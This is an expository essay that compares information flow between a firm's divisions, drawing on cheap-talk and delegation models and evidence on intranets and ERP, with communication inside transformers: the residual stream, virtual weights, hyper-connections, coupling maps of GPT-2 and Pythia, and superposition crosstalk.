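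Units belong in the same division when the transfers between them are unpredictable, whatever their size. Suppose a foundry sends an assembly hall exactly 1,000 castings every week, while a repair shop sends it anywhere from 0 to 80 refurbished motors, depending on what has broken down. If the hall can share a division with only one of them, it should be the repair shop, because a standing order is enough to coordinate the castings.

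This makes it hard to infer causes from an organization's structure. A firm that follows Crémer's rule puts the boundaries between its divisions where little information needs to cross. The channels between those divisions can be thin because the divisions already have little news to exchange, so the thin channels didn't make them autonomous, and widening the channels would change very little. Some firms can't draw their boundaries this way. If the foundry's deliveries to several divisions all vary with demand, any grouping leaves some unpredictable traffic crossing a boundary, and bandwidth matters there.

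Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the links inside its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles halve every hour, and differences between rooms halve every day. Two cubicles in one room that start 16 degrees apart are a quarter of a degree apart after six hours. Two rooms that start 20 degrees apart still differ by almost 17 degrees at that point. After six days, the difference between the rooms has shrunk to 0.3 degrees.

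In the short run, then, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the others affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon thought that the boundaries of departments work much like the walls, since most people in an organization deal regularly with one superior and a small number of subordinates and colleagues. A monthly report with one figure per department is a kind of thermometer. It serves head office quite well as long as the department settles its internal affairs much faster than conditions outside it change. (The leaking seals on line 3 were a case where the average was fine and the detail mattered.)

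Weak links between the building's rooms delay the evening-out of temperatures but do not prevent it. The rooms stay at different temperatures only if something keeps heating one of them. In a firm, a monthly bonus that rewards the sales department for its own sales could act as that heat source.

Some divisions are also older than the organization they belong to. Simon argued that complex systems form much faster from smaller units that are already stable. He noted that Alexander the Great's empire split after his death into some of the major units that had composed it. A company assembled through mergers may contain parts whose habits and loyalties formed before there was any communication channel between them.

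### What a sender leaves out on purpose

Even a free channel with unlimited capacity can carry very little information if the sender would gain by misleading the receiver. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a case in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose a plant needs between 0 and 12 million dollars for repairs, with every amount equally likely, and only the plant manager knows how much. Head office wants to pay exactly what the plant needs, while the manager always wants 1 million more. For each side, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the amount paid and the amount it prefers. If head office believed any figure it received, a manager who needed 6 million would report 7. Head office would learn to subtract a million, the manager would then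 report 8, and so on, so no exact figure would stay credible.

If the manager can report only "under 4 million" or "over 4 million", head office can respond with the average of each range, which is 2 million or 8 million. A manager who needs exactly 4 million would like 5 million, which is 3 million away from either payment, so they have no reason to prefer one report over the other. Managers who need less do better with "under 4 million", and those who need more do better with "over 4 million". Both sides can therefore rely on this vague report, but a plant that needs 5 million and a plant that needs 11 million both receive 8 million.

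The report can't be any finer, because each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the manager's bias. The first range is 4 million long and the second 8 million, so there is no room for a third, which would have to be longer still. The report therefore carries about 0.92 bits, however much the channel could carry. If the manager wanted only half a million too much, the ranges could be 0–2, 2–6 and 6–12 million, and the report would carry about 1.46 bits. If the manager wanted 3 million too much, head office couldn't believe anything the manager said.

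Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria in their more general model always have this form, with the sender in effect reporting only a range. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces a part of the proof that contained incorrect statements, but the theorem still holds.

In this case, the causation runs opposite to the second premise. Separate aims reduce the effective bandwidth, and adding nominal bandwidth doesn't help. This result depends on head office having only the manager's word to go on. An engineer from head office who inspects the plant can get a much better estimate, and a manager who expects to deal with the same people for twenty years has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to report accurately.

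### Frankness towards headquarters and towards colleagues

The casing example simplifies the model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008), where local conditions can take any value within a range. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's profits and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ the managers want what is best for the firm, and at λ = 1 they care only about their own division. The parameter δ measures how much it matters that the two decisions match.

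In a decentralized firm, the managers talk to each other and then each makes one decision. In a centralized firm, both report to a headquarters manager, who makes both decisions to maximize total profit. Messages can be any length. When λ = ½, everyone tells the truth and the two arrangements do equally well.

With any higher λ, managers exaggerate how unusual their local conditions are, and listeners discount what they hear. The share of the original uncertainty that remains after the best possible report is

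S = b / (3 + 4b),

where b measures the temptation to exaggerate. It equals (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ) towards headquarters and (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ) towards the other division.

When two managers are completely selfish (λ = 1) and matching matters moderately (δ = 0.5), communication leaves headquarters with about 8% of its uncertainty about each division and the managers with 20% of theirs about each other. When matching matters ten times as much (δ = 5), headquarters is left with 13% and the managers with 15%. The managers become less frank with headquarters because they expect it to impose a compromise and try to shift that compromise in their favor, but they become franker with each other because a mismatch would now hurt them both.

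Reports to headquarters are still more informative, but the gap almost disappears. As a result, the firm can be better off leaving decisions to the divisions even when coordination is extremely important. Alonso and colleagues find that decentralization is always better when λ is between ½ and 17/28 (about 0.61). Centralization is better only when managers are strongly biased and the need for coordination is high. Divisions in this model therefore keep their authority even though messages are free to send.

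Alonso and colleagues use General Motors as an example. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. Each division's head kept absolute control over its operations. Sloan later wrote that the usual result of a meeting was simply that information passed from one division to all the others. He was describing his own invention, so his praise deserves some skepticism. Still, General Motors deliberately increased communication between its divisions and kept them autonomous, and Sloan saw no conflict between the two.

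Paying managers for the results of the whole company would push λ towards ½, and in the model a firm would always want to do this. In practice, a manager whose pay depends mainly on other people's divisions has less reason to work hard on their own division. Payments can also affect who makes a decision. In Foerster and Habermacher's (2025) model, a principal and a better-informed agent can pay each other. These payments can move a decision from the principal to the agent when that raises the pair's total payoff, even though the agent knows nothing new and the channel is the same.

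### What firms did when communication became cheaper

Bloom and colleagues build on a theory by Luis Garicano, one of the coauthors, about who learns to solve which problems. Suppose a worker meets one problem an hour, solves 80% of them alone and takes the rest to a manager, who spends 15 minutes on each. Each worker then uses an average of three minutes of the manager's time per hour, so one manager can help 20 workers. If a better connection halves the time per question, the firm can spend less on training and let workers ask more often. One manager can still help 20 workers if they ask for help with 40% of their problems, but the workers then make fewer decisions themselves.

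The theory predicts that communication technology moves decisions up the hierarchy. Databases and other tools that make information easier to find should move decisions down, because workers who can look up an answer don't need to ask a manager.

To test this, Bloom and colleagues used a telephone survey from the summer of 2006, which covered manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. They matched about 1,000 of these firms, in the United States and seven European countries, with a commercial database on the technology in their plants. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers. Bloom and colleagues measured each manager's autonomy as the average score on the four questions.

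They measured communication by whether a firm had an intranet (leased lines or similar connections between its sites), and access to information by whether it had enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines data on production, orders, stocks, finance and staff in one system. With both technologies in the same analysis, plant managers in firms with an intranet had 0.188 standard deviations less autonomy, and those in firms with ERP had 0.192 more. The analysis controlled for country, industry, size, staff education and several other differences.

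These effects are modest. About 35% of the firms had an intranet, so a gap of 0.188 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in autonomy. The intranet estimate is also not very certain. When Bloom and colleagues allow for similarities between firms in the same industry and country, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to almost exactly zero. The effect of intranets on production workers' control over their own pace and tasks had the expected sign but could easily be due to chance.

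Firms choose their own technology, and a firm that wants tight central control might buy an intranet for that purpose. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this using national differences in the price of leased lines. Where the lines were expensive, industries that normally rely on intranets had fewer of them, and their plant managers had more autonomy. For ERP, they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP is based, since firms nearby adopted such systems more often. Both tests strengthened the original results. When they combined the tests in a smaller sample, however, only the ERP effect remained even weakly significant, and they concede that line prices and distance from Walldorf predict adoption less well than they would like.

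The study supports a limited form of the second premise. Some local discretion exists because asking headquarters is difficult, and it shrinks when asking becomes easier. An intranet is a small step for a plant that already has telephones and email, so the low figure is not an upper limit on how much the difficulty of communicating explains. Communication changed much more in the century between the powerful ambassador and the present one.

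The ERP result fits the bandwidth argument less well. ERP is the closest thing many firms have to a single store of information that every part can read and update, yet it went together with more autonomy for plant managers. The survey can't show whether managers used that freedom to pursue the firm's aims or their own, because its questions were about who decides, and nobody measured what the managers wanted. In what they call a crude test, Bloom and colleagues checked whether bonuses or pay rises on promotion explained the pattern, and the estimates barely changed.

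Dessein and Santos (2003), in *The Demand for Coordination*, offer a reason why better communication can let a firm give people more freedom to change their work. They quote an account of camera design at Kodak, where separate groups designed the parts at the same time from one basic plan. The groups made changes, many of them improvements, but did not tell each other, and the parts did not fit together. To avoid this, a firm can forbid changes, or it can allow them and either have people talk constantly or give one person several of the parts to design.

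In their model, everyone shares the firm's aims. A firm with poor communication keeps people to fixed rules and narrow jobs. As communication improves, the firm gains from letting them adapt to local conditions. That creates new coordination problems, which the firm handles with more communication and broader jobs. The result is often less specialization, because the growth in discretion outweighs the opposing effect in the model, which is that better communication makes it easier for specialists to fit their work together.

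If a mismatch between the pump maker's casings costs nine times as much as before, loyal managers who can't talk to each other will move only 0.3 mm from the standard, because ending up on opposite sides of it would be too expensive. If they can talk and find that their customers want the same thing, both will move the full 3 mm.

Easier communication therefore tends to centralize decisions when it mainly connects subordinates to a superior who can answer their questions, as in Garicano's theory, and to decentralize them when it lets colleagues with common aims keep track of each other. Neither the theory nor the evidence shows that it changes what people want in either case.

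### How much of the autonomy bandwidth explains

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains why economists have trouble accounting for managers if communication costs nothing. According to the revelation principle, a firm that has everyone report what they know to one centre and follow its instructions can achieve anything it could achieve by delegating decisions. The theorem assumes that communication and complicated contracts are free, that the centre can bind itself in advance to how it will use the reports, and that employees do not collude. An explanation of why real firms delegate must drop at least one of these assumptions, and free communication is an obvious candidate.

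In a hypothetical firm where communication is free, the divisions decide nothing. The centre still has to design payments that make it worthwhile for people to report honestly and follow orders, because free communication doesn't change their aims.

Limited bandwidth explains well why organizations make so many decisions locally and why loyal divisions can work against each other, but on its own it doesn't explain well why divisions want different things. When two departments undermine each other, an observer would need to know what information each one had before deciding whether the problem is limited communication or conflicting goals.

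However, narrow channels can lead indirectly to separate aims, and this is the best defence of the second premise. Head office can't watch a division manager all day, so it rewards what it can see, such as the division's own profit. This pay scheme gives the manager a reason to put the division first, which keeps the division's aims separate from the company's.

Trucking provides some evidence for this. Bloom and colleagues cite work by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard on the on-board computers that trucking companies installed, which made it easier to check how carefully drivers drove. According to Baker and Hubbard, companies responded by bringing more of the driving in-house, giving drivers less freedom, and using monitoring in place of some financial incentives.

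The computers worked because they recorded the driving directly. A better radio would only have let the driver give a longer account, which the company would have had the same reasons to doubt. Even with the computer on board, a driver may care more about getting home early than about the engine. As with the stock clerk's private wishes, the company has only stopped that preference from affecting what the firm does. The preference existed before the channel did, and if drivers had had no preferences of their own, the company could have relied on the radio.

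## How the parts of a transformer communicate

The third premise of the bandwidth argument is that the channels inside a trained neural network are not narrow in the relevant way. For a transformer, this mostly concerns the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a study of how language models represent uncertainty, describes the stream as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Unlike a firm's departments, which can bypass the monthly report by talking directly, two layers of a transformer have no other channel.

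### One position, step by step

In a simplified example, the stream at the last position in "The key to the cabinets" has only four numbers. The pass begins when the network looks up "cabinets" in a table and writes the numbers it finds, called the token's embedding, into the stream. In this example, the embedding is (1, 0, 2, 0).

In an early layer, an attention head reads the stream at the position of "key", where the numbers encode a singular subject. The head converts this into (3, 3, 0, 0) and adds it to the stream at the last position, which now holds (4, 3, 2, 0). The 4 is the sum of 1 from the embedding and 3 from the head, but that split can't be recovered from the 4 alone.

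Many layers later, a neuron reads the stream by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results (a linear projection). With the weights (2, 1, −1, 0), it gets 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 9. The embedding contributes 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the 9 comes entirely from what the head wrote. The neuron might then add (0, 0, 0, 9) to the stream. After the last layer, the network reads the stream to score every possible next token, and a large fourth number could raise the score of "is".

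Another neuron with the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) would read 4 − 3 = 1 from the same stream. That 1 comes entirely from the embedding, since the head's two 3s cancel out. The two neurons therefore read different information from the same four numbers.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position i, as a given layer receives it, as

xᵢ = emb(tᵢ) + pos(i) + Σ Δ_c(i).

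Here emb(tᵢ) is the embedding of the token at position i, and pos(i) is a set of numbers that marks the position (some models supply this information in another way). The sum runs over all the heads and neurons in earlier layers, and Δ_c(i) is what component c added.

Nothing in this sum fades with distance. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later part deletes it, for example by adding (−3, −3, 0, 0) in the case above. They saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, which would free space for other messages. Real transformers also rescale the stream before each read, which multiplies everything a part reads at that position by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same.

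### Virtual weights

Since reading and writing are only multiplication and addition, anyone who knows the weights can calculate how strongly an earlier part can affect a later one. The head above writes some multiple of (1, 1, 0, 0), and the first neuron reads with (2, 1, −1, 0). Multiplying these lists number by number and adding gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the neuron's reading rises by three whenever the head's multiple rises by one. Elhage and colleagues call such a number a virtual weight. The network does not store it anywhere, but it behaves as if a wire of that strength ran from the head to the neuron. For two whole layers, the virtual weights form a matrix,

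V = W_in · W_out,

where W_out contains the earlier layer's writing weights and W_in the later layer's reading weights.

This formula doesn't include the number of layers between the writer and the reader, so a head in layer 2 can affect a neuron in layer 90 as directly as it can affect a neuron in layer 3. In Williamson's hierarchy, every extra level loses part of the message. The layers between a writer and a reader in a transformer can also corrupt a message, by deleting it or by adding something else that the reader picks up along with it, but they don't have to decode the message for it to reach the reader.

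### How much the stream could carry

If a model's residual stream has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, its nominal bandwidth is 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits per position each time a layer reads it. Speech, at 39 bits a second, would take about 56 minutes to convey that many bits.

This is an upper bound, and probably a very loose one. The stream's contents depend entirely on the text so far, and if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token supplies at most about 17 bits. At the tenth token, the stream cannot hold more than about 170 bits about the text, though it can hold many results that the layers have computed from it. A text would need nearly 8,000 tokens to fill the stream even in principle. Signals that share the stream can also interfere with one another, which reduces how much later layers can recover.

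No single part receives the whole stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Each is a weighted sum of all 8,192 numbers in the stream, so a head with 128 dimensions can copy at most 128 × 16 = 2,048 bits, about as much information as 52 seconds of speech. If it copies from several earlier positions at once, it has to blend them into the same 128 numbers. A neuron reads a single weighted sum, which carries at most 16 bits, or two or three syllables' worth of information.

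Together, the parts of a layer can cover much more of the residual stream than any one part can. If a layer has 64 attention heads that each read 128 dimensions, the heads together read 8,192 numbers, as many as the stream has. A layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer would then contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons write to it. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the stream's bandwidth to be in very high demand.

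### The stream and the chain of command

Employees often need permission to open another department's files, but every part of a transformer can read everything that earlier layers have written at its position. Attention heads can also read earlier positions. However, heads in the same layer cannot read each other's results, and early layers receive what later layers have written only through the token that the network adds to the text.

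The next layer can use a result immediately, and a whole pass usually takes a small fraction of a second. But the layers run in order, so within a pass, layer 59 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 60.

The biggest difference between organizations and transformers may be how much they can read at once. A manager can listen to only one worker at a time, while all the heads in a layer read simultaneously in every pass, and none of them has to skip one message to take in another. Some designs reduce the amount of reading by switching on only a few of their neurons for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, gives its larger model 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), of which 49 billion are active for any one token, so most of that model's neurons do not read a given position.

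In a firm, the sender usually writes the summary and has to guess what the reader needs, whereas in a transformer the reader's weights produce the summary by reducing 8,192 numbers to 128 or to one. Training adjusts the writers' and readers' weights together towards the same objective, so the two can develop a common code and avoid the communication problems that Crémer and colleagues described for departments with different vocabularies.

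But these weights are fixed after training. An attention head computes which positions to read in every pass, but it always reads the same directions there. If an earlier layer wrote the detail about the heat in a direction that the head doesn't read, the head can't retrieve it. A director who hears that line 3 "had trouble with some part" can ask what kind of trouble.

A write to the stream doesn't specify a sender or an addressee. It reaches whichever later parts read along its direction. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that early features remain in the sum but are no longer individually addressable, so layer 30 cannot directly select the output of layer 3. *Attention Residuals* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that allows this by replacing the fixed sum with a learned selection among the outputs of earlier layers. In a model with 48 billion parameters, the change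 improved performance on every task the team evaluated, so the fixed sum probably makes some earlier results hard to retrieve.

### Narrow openings onto a wide stream

Every part of a transformer is connected to the stream, but not necessarily to every other part. A stream with 8,192 dimensions has room for 64 separate slices of 128. Two heads that use different slices do not interact, and Elhage and colleagues note that heads can do this very easily.

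A slice of the residual stream can also be too small for the information it has to carry. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in *Talking Heads* (2024) that language models pass some features from early to later layers through channels of only a few dimensions. When a text contained many items that the model might need to copy, the items crowded the channel and the model had trouble copying the right one. The attention heads involved did not use the rest of the stream for this purpose, so it did not relieve the crowding.

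Recent attempts to widen the stream provide a more general test of where the limit lies. In a design called Hyper-Connections, the network keeps several parallel streams, usually four, and updates them by the rule

X_next = B X + C F(A X).

X is the set of streams and F is the layer's calculation. A blends the streams into one input of the ordinary width, C distributes the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that repeated unconstrained mixing could amplify signals up to 3,000-fold in a model with 27 billion parameters. They fixed this by requiring each row and column of B to add up to 1, so that mixing moves information between the streams without changing their total. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the constrained version.

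Four streams of 8,192 numbers have a combined nominal bandwidth of 524,288 bits per position. But each layer reads only one blend of 8,192 numbers, like a manager who gets the average of four reports instead of the reports themselves.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, suspected that this was why using more than four streams had brought little benefit. They divided each layer into groups and let every group read its own blend and write its own output. This made training 10% more efficient than a comparable design with one shared blend, and 35% more efficient than a plain stream. The new design also clearly benefited from going from four to eight streams, which had barely helped the older one. Access to the stream evidently limited these models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, more than its width did.

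A network may not fully use the streams it has. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that both the signal and the interpretable features tend to concentrate in one dominant stream, and that after an early stage the streams often exchange little. It isn't clear how much that exchange matters. In Xie and colleagues' early experiments, mixing between streams accounted for most of the improvement, but *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that a simpler design without mixing performed comparably in models with 15 and 30 billion parameters. A fourfold increase in a stream's nominal bandwidth is therefore a poor measure of how much more the network's parts communicate.

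### A map of possible channels

Wang set out to chart every possible connection in a transformer from its weights alone, without running it on any text. The maps cover seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For a writer with writing weights W and a reader with reading weights R, the strength of the connection is the coupling coefficient

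C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The numerator is the overall size of the virtual weights between the two parts, and the denominator corrects for how large their own weights are.

In the four-number example, the first neuron's coupling to the head is 3/(√6 × √2) ≈ 0.87. The second neuron's coupling is 0 because it receives nothing that the head writes. If a writer and a reader point in random directions in a stream with d dimensions, C² averages exactly 1/d. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the chance level of C is 1/√768 ≈ 0.036.

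Each pair of heads gets three scores, because a head reads the stream for three purposes. It forms a query (what to look for), compares it with a key at each position (what that position contains), and copies a value from the positions that match. In the seven models, between 70% and 89% of these scores were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with 4–6% in untrained models. Wang calls a pair "super-coupled" if its score is that far above chance and "avoidant" if it is that far below. In an avoidant pair, the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than it would if their directions were random.

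The shares for GPT-2 small are as follows.

| What the later head uses the earlier head's output for | Super-coupled pairs | Avoidant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

Heads thus often influence which positions later heads attend to, but in most pairs the earlier head has little effect on the content that the later head copies. Wang found this in all seven models but does not settle why. One plausible reason is that a head copies the item it needs more cleanly if it does not also copy other heads' output.

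A pair of heads can score far above chance and still be only weakly connected. Wang shows the calculation for one pair in GPT-2 that scored 15.7 standard deviations above chance. A pair that shared nothing would have scored 36 below, so this pair's C² was only about 44% higher than chance. Two heads that used the same 64 directions, all to the same degree, would have a C² 12 times chance. Most of the super-coupled pairs therefore probably use slightly aligned directions rather than a private channel.

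Published copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training show that avoidance develops later than coupling. After the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, 73% of the smallest model's query scores and 61% of its key scores were above chance, and none were below. Avoidance appeared in these scores between steps 1,000 and 4,000. By the end of training, 63% of the value scores were avoidant, up from 7% at step 1,000. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters went through the same stages in the same order. Training undoes much of the early communication, which suggests that free communication is not always an advantage.

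Two heads with little or no direct communication can still be connected through a third part, which reads what one head wrote and writes something that the other reads. The message then depends on an intermediary, as it would in a firm.

### Five communities in GPT-2

To find the most important connections, Wang selected the head-to-head channels whose scores stood out even among trained pairs of the same type and distance. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and 1,051 of its 28,512 possible channels passed this test, or just under 4%. These channels connect 133 of the 144 heads into one network, which a standard clustering method divides into five communities of 19 to 38 heads.

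The boundaries between these communities are quite open. Judging from the clustering score Wang reports and the sizes of the communities, about half of the links run inside a community and half run between communities. By chance, about a fifth would run inside. Most people would not call a firm divided if its departments had half of their contacts with other departments.

Each community spans at least 8 of the 12 layers, so the communities are not successive stages of processing either. The median distance between linked heads is five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs. Links become more common with distance, connecting 6.4% of pairs of heads in neighboring layers and 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart. In the full set of scores, heads in the first layer couple weakly to those in the next seven, but strongly to the last two layers and to the final read that scores the next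 token.

Direct connections between individual neurons are much rarer. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs in which one neuron could write to another, and about 14 of them should have a coupling of 0.2 or more by chance. Wang counted 140,927, but that is still only one pair in about 4,400. Most of the other pairs are no more aligned than random directions.

### Switching off one community

To check whether the map's communities relate to what the model does, Wang tested one of them on in-context copying, the ability to continue a passage that has already appeared in the same text. The model received 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The first block is unpredictable, but GPT-2 predicts the second very well because it can look up what came next the first time. Researchers already knew that attention heads called "induction heads" do much of this copying, and all five that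 Wang identified in GPT-2 small were in a single community of 30 heads.

Wang then froze the output of all 30 heads at its average value, so they no longer passed on any information about the text. This removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on the second block, while freezing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9%. These two losses add up to more than the loss from freezing all 30, so the two groups must do partly overlapping work. The map had grouped them together before anyone looked at what they did.

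This is strong evidence that coupling in the weights can reveal heads that work together, at least for one skill in one model. Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and did not test the other four. The 30 heads also do more than copy. When all of them were frozen, the probability that GPT-2 assigned to the correct next token in ordinary text typically fell by about 40%.

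The same experiment on five other models gave mixed results. GPT-2-medium behaved much like GPT-2 small: freezing the community destroyed 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for random sets. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, so it was hardly specialized. Freezing it still destroyed 97.1%, while freezing equally large sets of heads from outside it destroyed only 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, random sets destroyed 63.5% or 97.1%, depending on how Wang drew them, so that result is not evidence about its communities.

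In a related experiment, Wang removed directions of the stream instead of heads, choosing directions that many heads share and that mainly carry information about position. Removing two of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small destroyed 92.3% of its copying advantage, compared with 0.2% for two random dimensions. In the largest Pythia model, removing two of 4,096 destroyed 89.5%. But the probability that this model gave to the correct token in ordinary text also fell by a factor of more than 5,000, so it had lost much more than the ability to copy. Many heads evidently rely on some of the same directions, and the number of dimensions in the stream does not show how much the dimensions differ in importance.

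### Channels without traffic

Wang's map shows which parts could communicate, given their weights, but not whether they do so on a particular text. There is some evidence that neurons do communicate. Pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small with a coupling of at least 0.5 tend to be active together, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

Many other possible channels are probably useless. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. One of the largest made "utions" more likely after the token "IN", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the network normally outweighed its effect. Removing the least effective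 70% of the virtual weights reduced the probability that the model gave to the correct next token by only about 1%.

A model that small may waste a different share of its connections than GPT-2 does, and its virtual weights link different units from the heads on Wang's map. Still, the result makes it risky to infer from a large weight that two parts communicate. The mapped models are also old and small. Their developers released them between 2019 and 2023, and none has more than 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody has yet mapped a model with several parallel streams, where the parts that a given part can communicate with depend on how it blends the streams as well as on the directions it reads.

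## Superposition and the limits of a shared channel

Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and Elhage and colleagues point out that about as many neurons will read from it in the remaining layers. They call the residual stream at this point a "bottleneck activation". In a model with 4,096 dimensions, there are roughly 400,000 neurons on each side of it. If every neuron needed its own dimension, 99% of the earlier neurons could not write to the stream.

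Judging by their weights, some parts of the network may relieve the crowding by erasing old signals. Some neurons have writing weights that point almost opposite to their reading weights, so they subtract much of whatever signal they detect, and some attention heads seem to do the same at the current token. But a part that removes a signal in certain contexts for some other purpose could have the same weights.

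### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input, such as having a singular subject, that a network represents, usually as a direction in the stream. Features in perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other, but a stream with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than d features in nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some errors.

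The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two features that share a single number. The network writes +1 when feature A is present and −1 when B is present. One neuron can read A from the positive values and another can read B from the negative ones. If both features are present, the sum is zero and both seem absent. But if each is independently present 1% of the time, this happens only once in 10,000 cases. If the number were reserved for A, the network would miss B every time it occurred, which is once in 100 cases.

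Larger spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. The overlap between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions in d dimensions, it averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d = 4,096. Among 100,000 random directions in that space, the expected number of pairs with an overlap stronger than 0.1 (about six degrees from a right angle) is less than one. With 8,192 dimensions, about four billion directions could be drawn before the expected number reached one. For any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

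### The cost of reading one feature

Suppose the stream x is a sum of feature directions vⱼ of length 1, each multiplied by the strength aⱼ of its feature. A later part can estimate the strength of feature i by using vᵢ as its reading weights, as Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain. This gives

⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩,

where the sum covers all the other features. The term aᵢ is the signal and the sum is interference, or crosstalk.

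If k other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, each adds an error with variance 1/d. The variances of independent errors add up to k/d, so the crosstalk has a standard deviation of

√(k/d).

With 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, this is 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 active features, it is 0.49.

Suppose a reader treats a feature as present whenever the estimate is above 0.5. With 100 other features active, it wrongly detects an absent feature about once in 1,500 readings, and with 1,000 active, about once in six. Even at the lower rate, a reader that checks all 100,000 features a stream can represent will wrongly detect about 70, in addition to the 100 that are active.

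In the formula, crosstalk depends on the number of features active at once, but not on the number the stream can represent. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. A passage about tax law, for example, activates few features related to volcanoes or knitting. If all 100,000 features were active together, the crosstalk would be almost five times as strong as the signal.

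The example also gives a rough estimate of the effective bandwidth. Specifying which 100 of 100,000 features are active takes about 1,140 bits, roughly the information in 29 seconds of speech. This is less than 2% of the nominal capacity of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each. Including the strengths of the features would increase the estimate, and accounting for reading errors would reduce it.

Researchers have found evidence of superposition in real language models, though much of it concerns neurons rather than the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for over 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated phrases, and the models represented compounds such as "social security" by combining several of these neurons. In middle layers, some broader features,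 such as whether the text is Python code, seemed to have their own neurons.

Representing relations between things takes extra capacity. Wattenberg and Viégas note that adding a "duck" direction to a "capybara" direction cannot show which animal is sitting on the other. A network could solve this by using one set of directions for the animal on top and another for the animal below, but then it needs two directions for every animal. They also warn that whole channels between layers may overlap, with no clear boundary between them.

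### What training can improve

A network can do better than the calculation above, partly because its neurons can do more than add. A neuron can subtract 0.4 from its reading and output zero if the result is negative. This removes all crosstalk below 0.4, but it also reduces a true signal from 1 to 0.6.

Training can also choose better directions than random ones, but it cannot remove much of the total overlap. For N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of N(N − d)/d for the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs. Random directions average N(N − 1)/d. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible arrangement has only 4% less squared overlap than a random one, which reduces the typical crosstalk by 2%.

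However, training can decide which features interfere with each other. It can give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together, like A and B above, and keep apart features that often do. In some small models that Shi and colleagues describe, the most important features get their own dimensions, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important are missing.

The overlap between two directions also stays the same after training. If the "volcano" feature slightly raises the reading for "knitting", it does so every time, so another part of the network can learn to cancel the effect. Researchers found such a correction in a small trained network, where one neuron suppressed an output that another neuron would otherwise have wrongly activated.

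### Storage and computation

The √(k/d) formula gives the typical error, but the worst-case error is much larger. If 64 active features each overlap with the one being read by 1/64, all with the same sign, their crosstalk adds up to 1, as much as the signal itself. With random signs, the typical error would be only 0.125. Guaranteeing low error for every possible combination of features therefore requires far more width than achieving low error on average.

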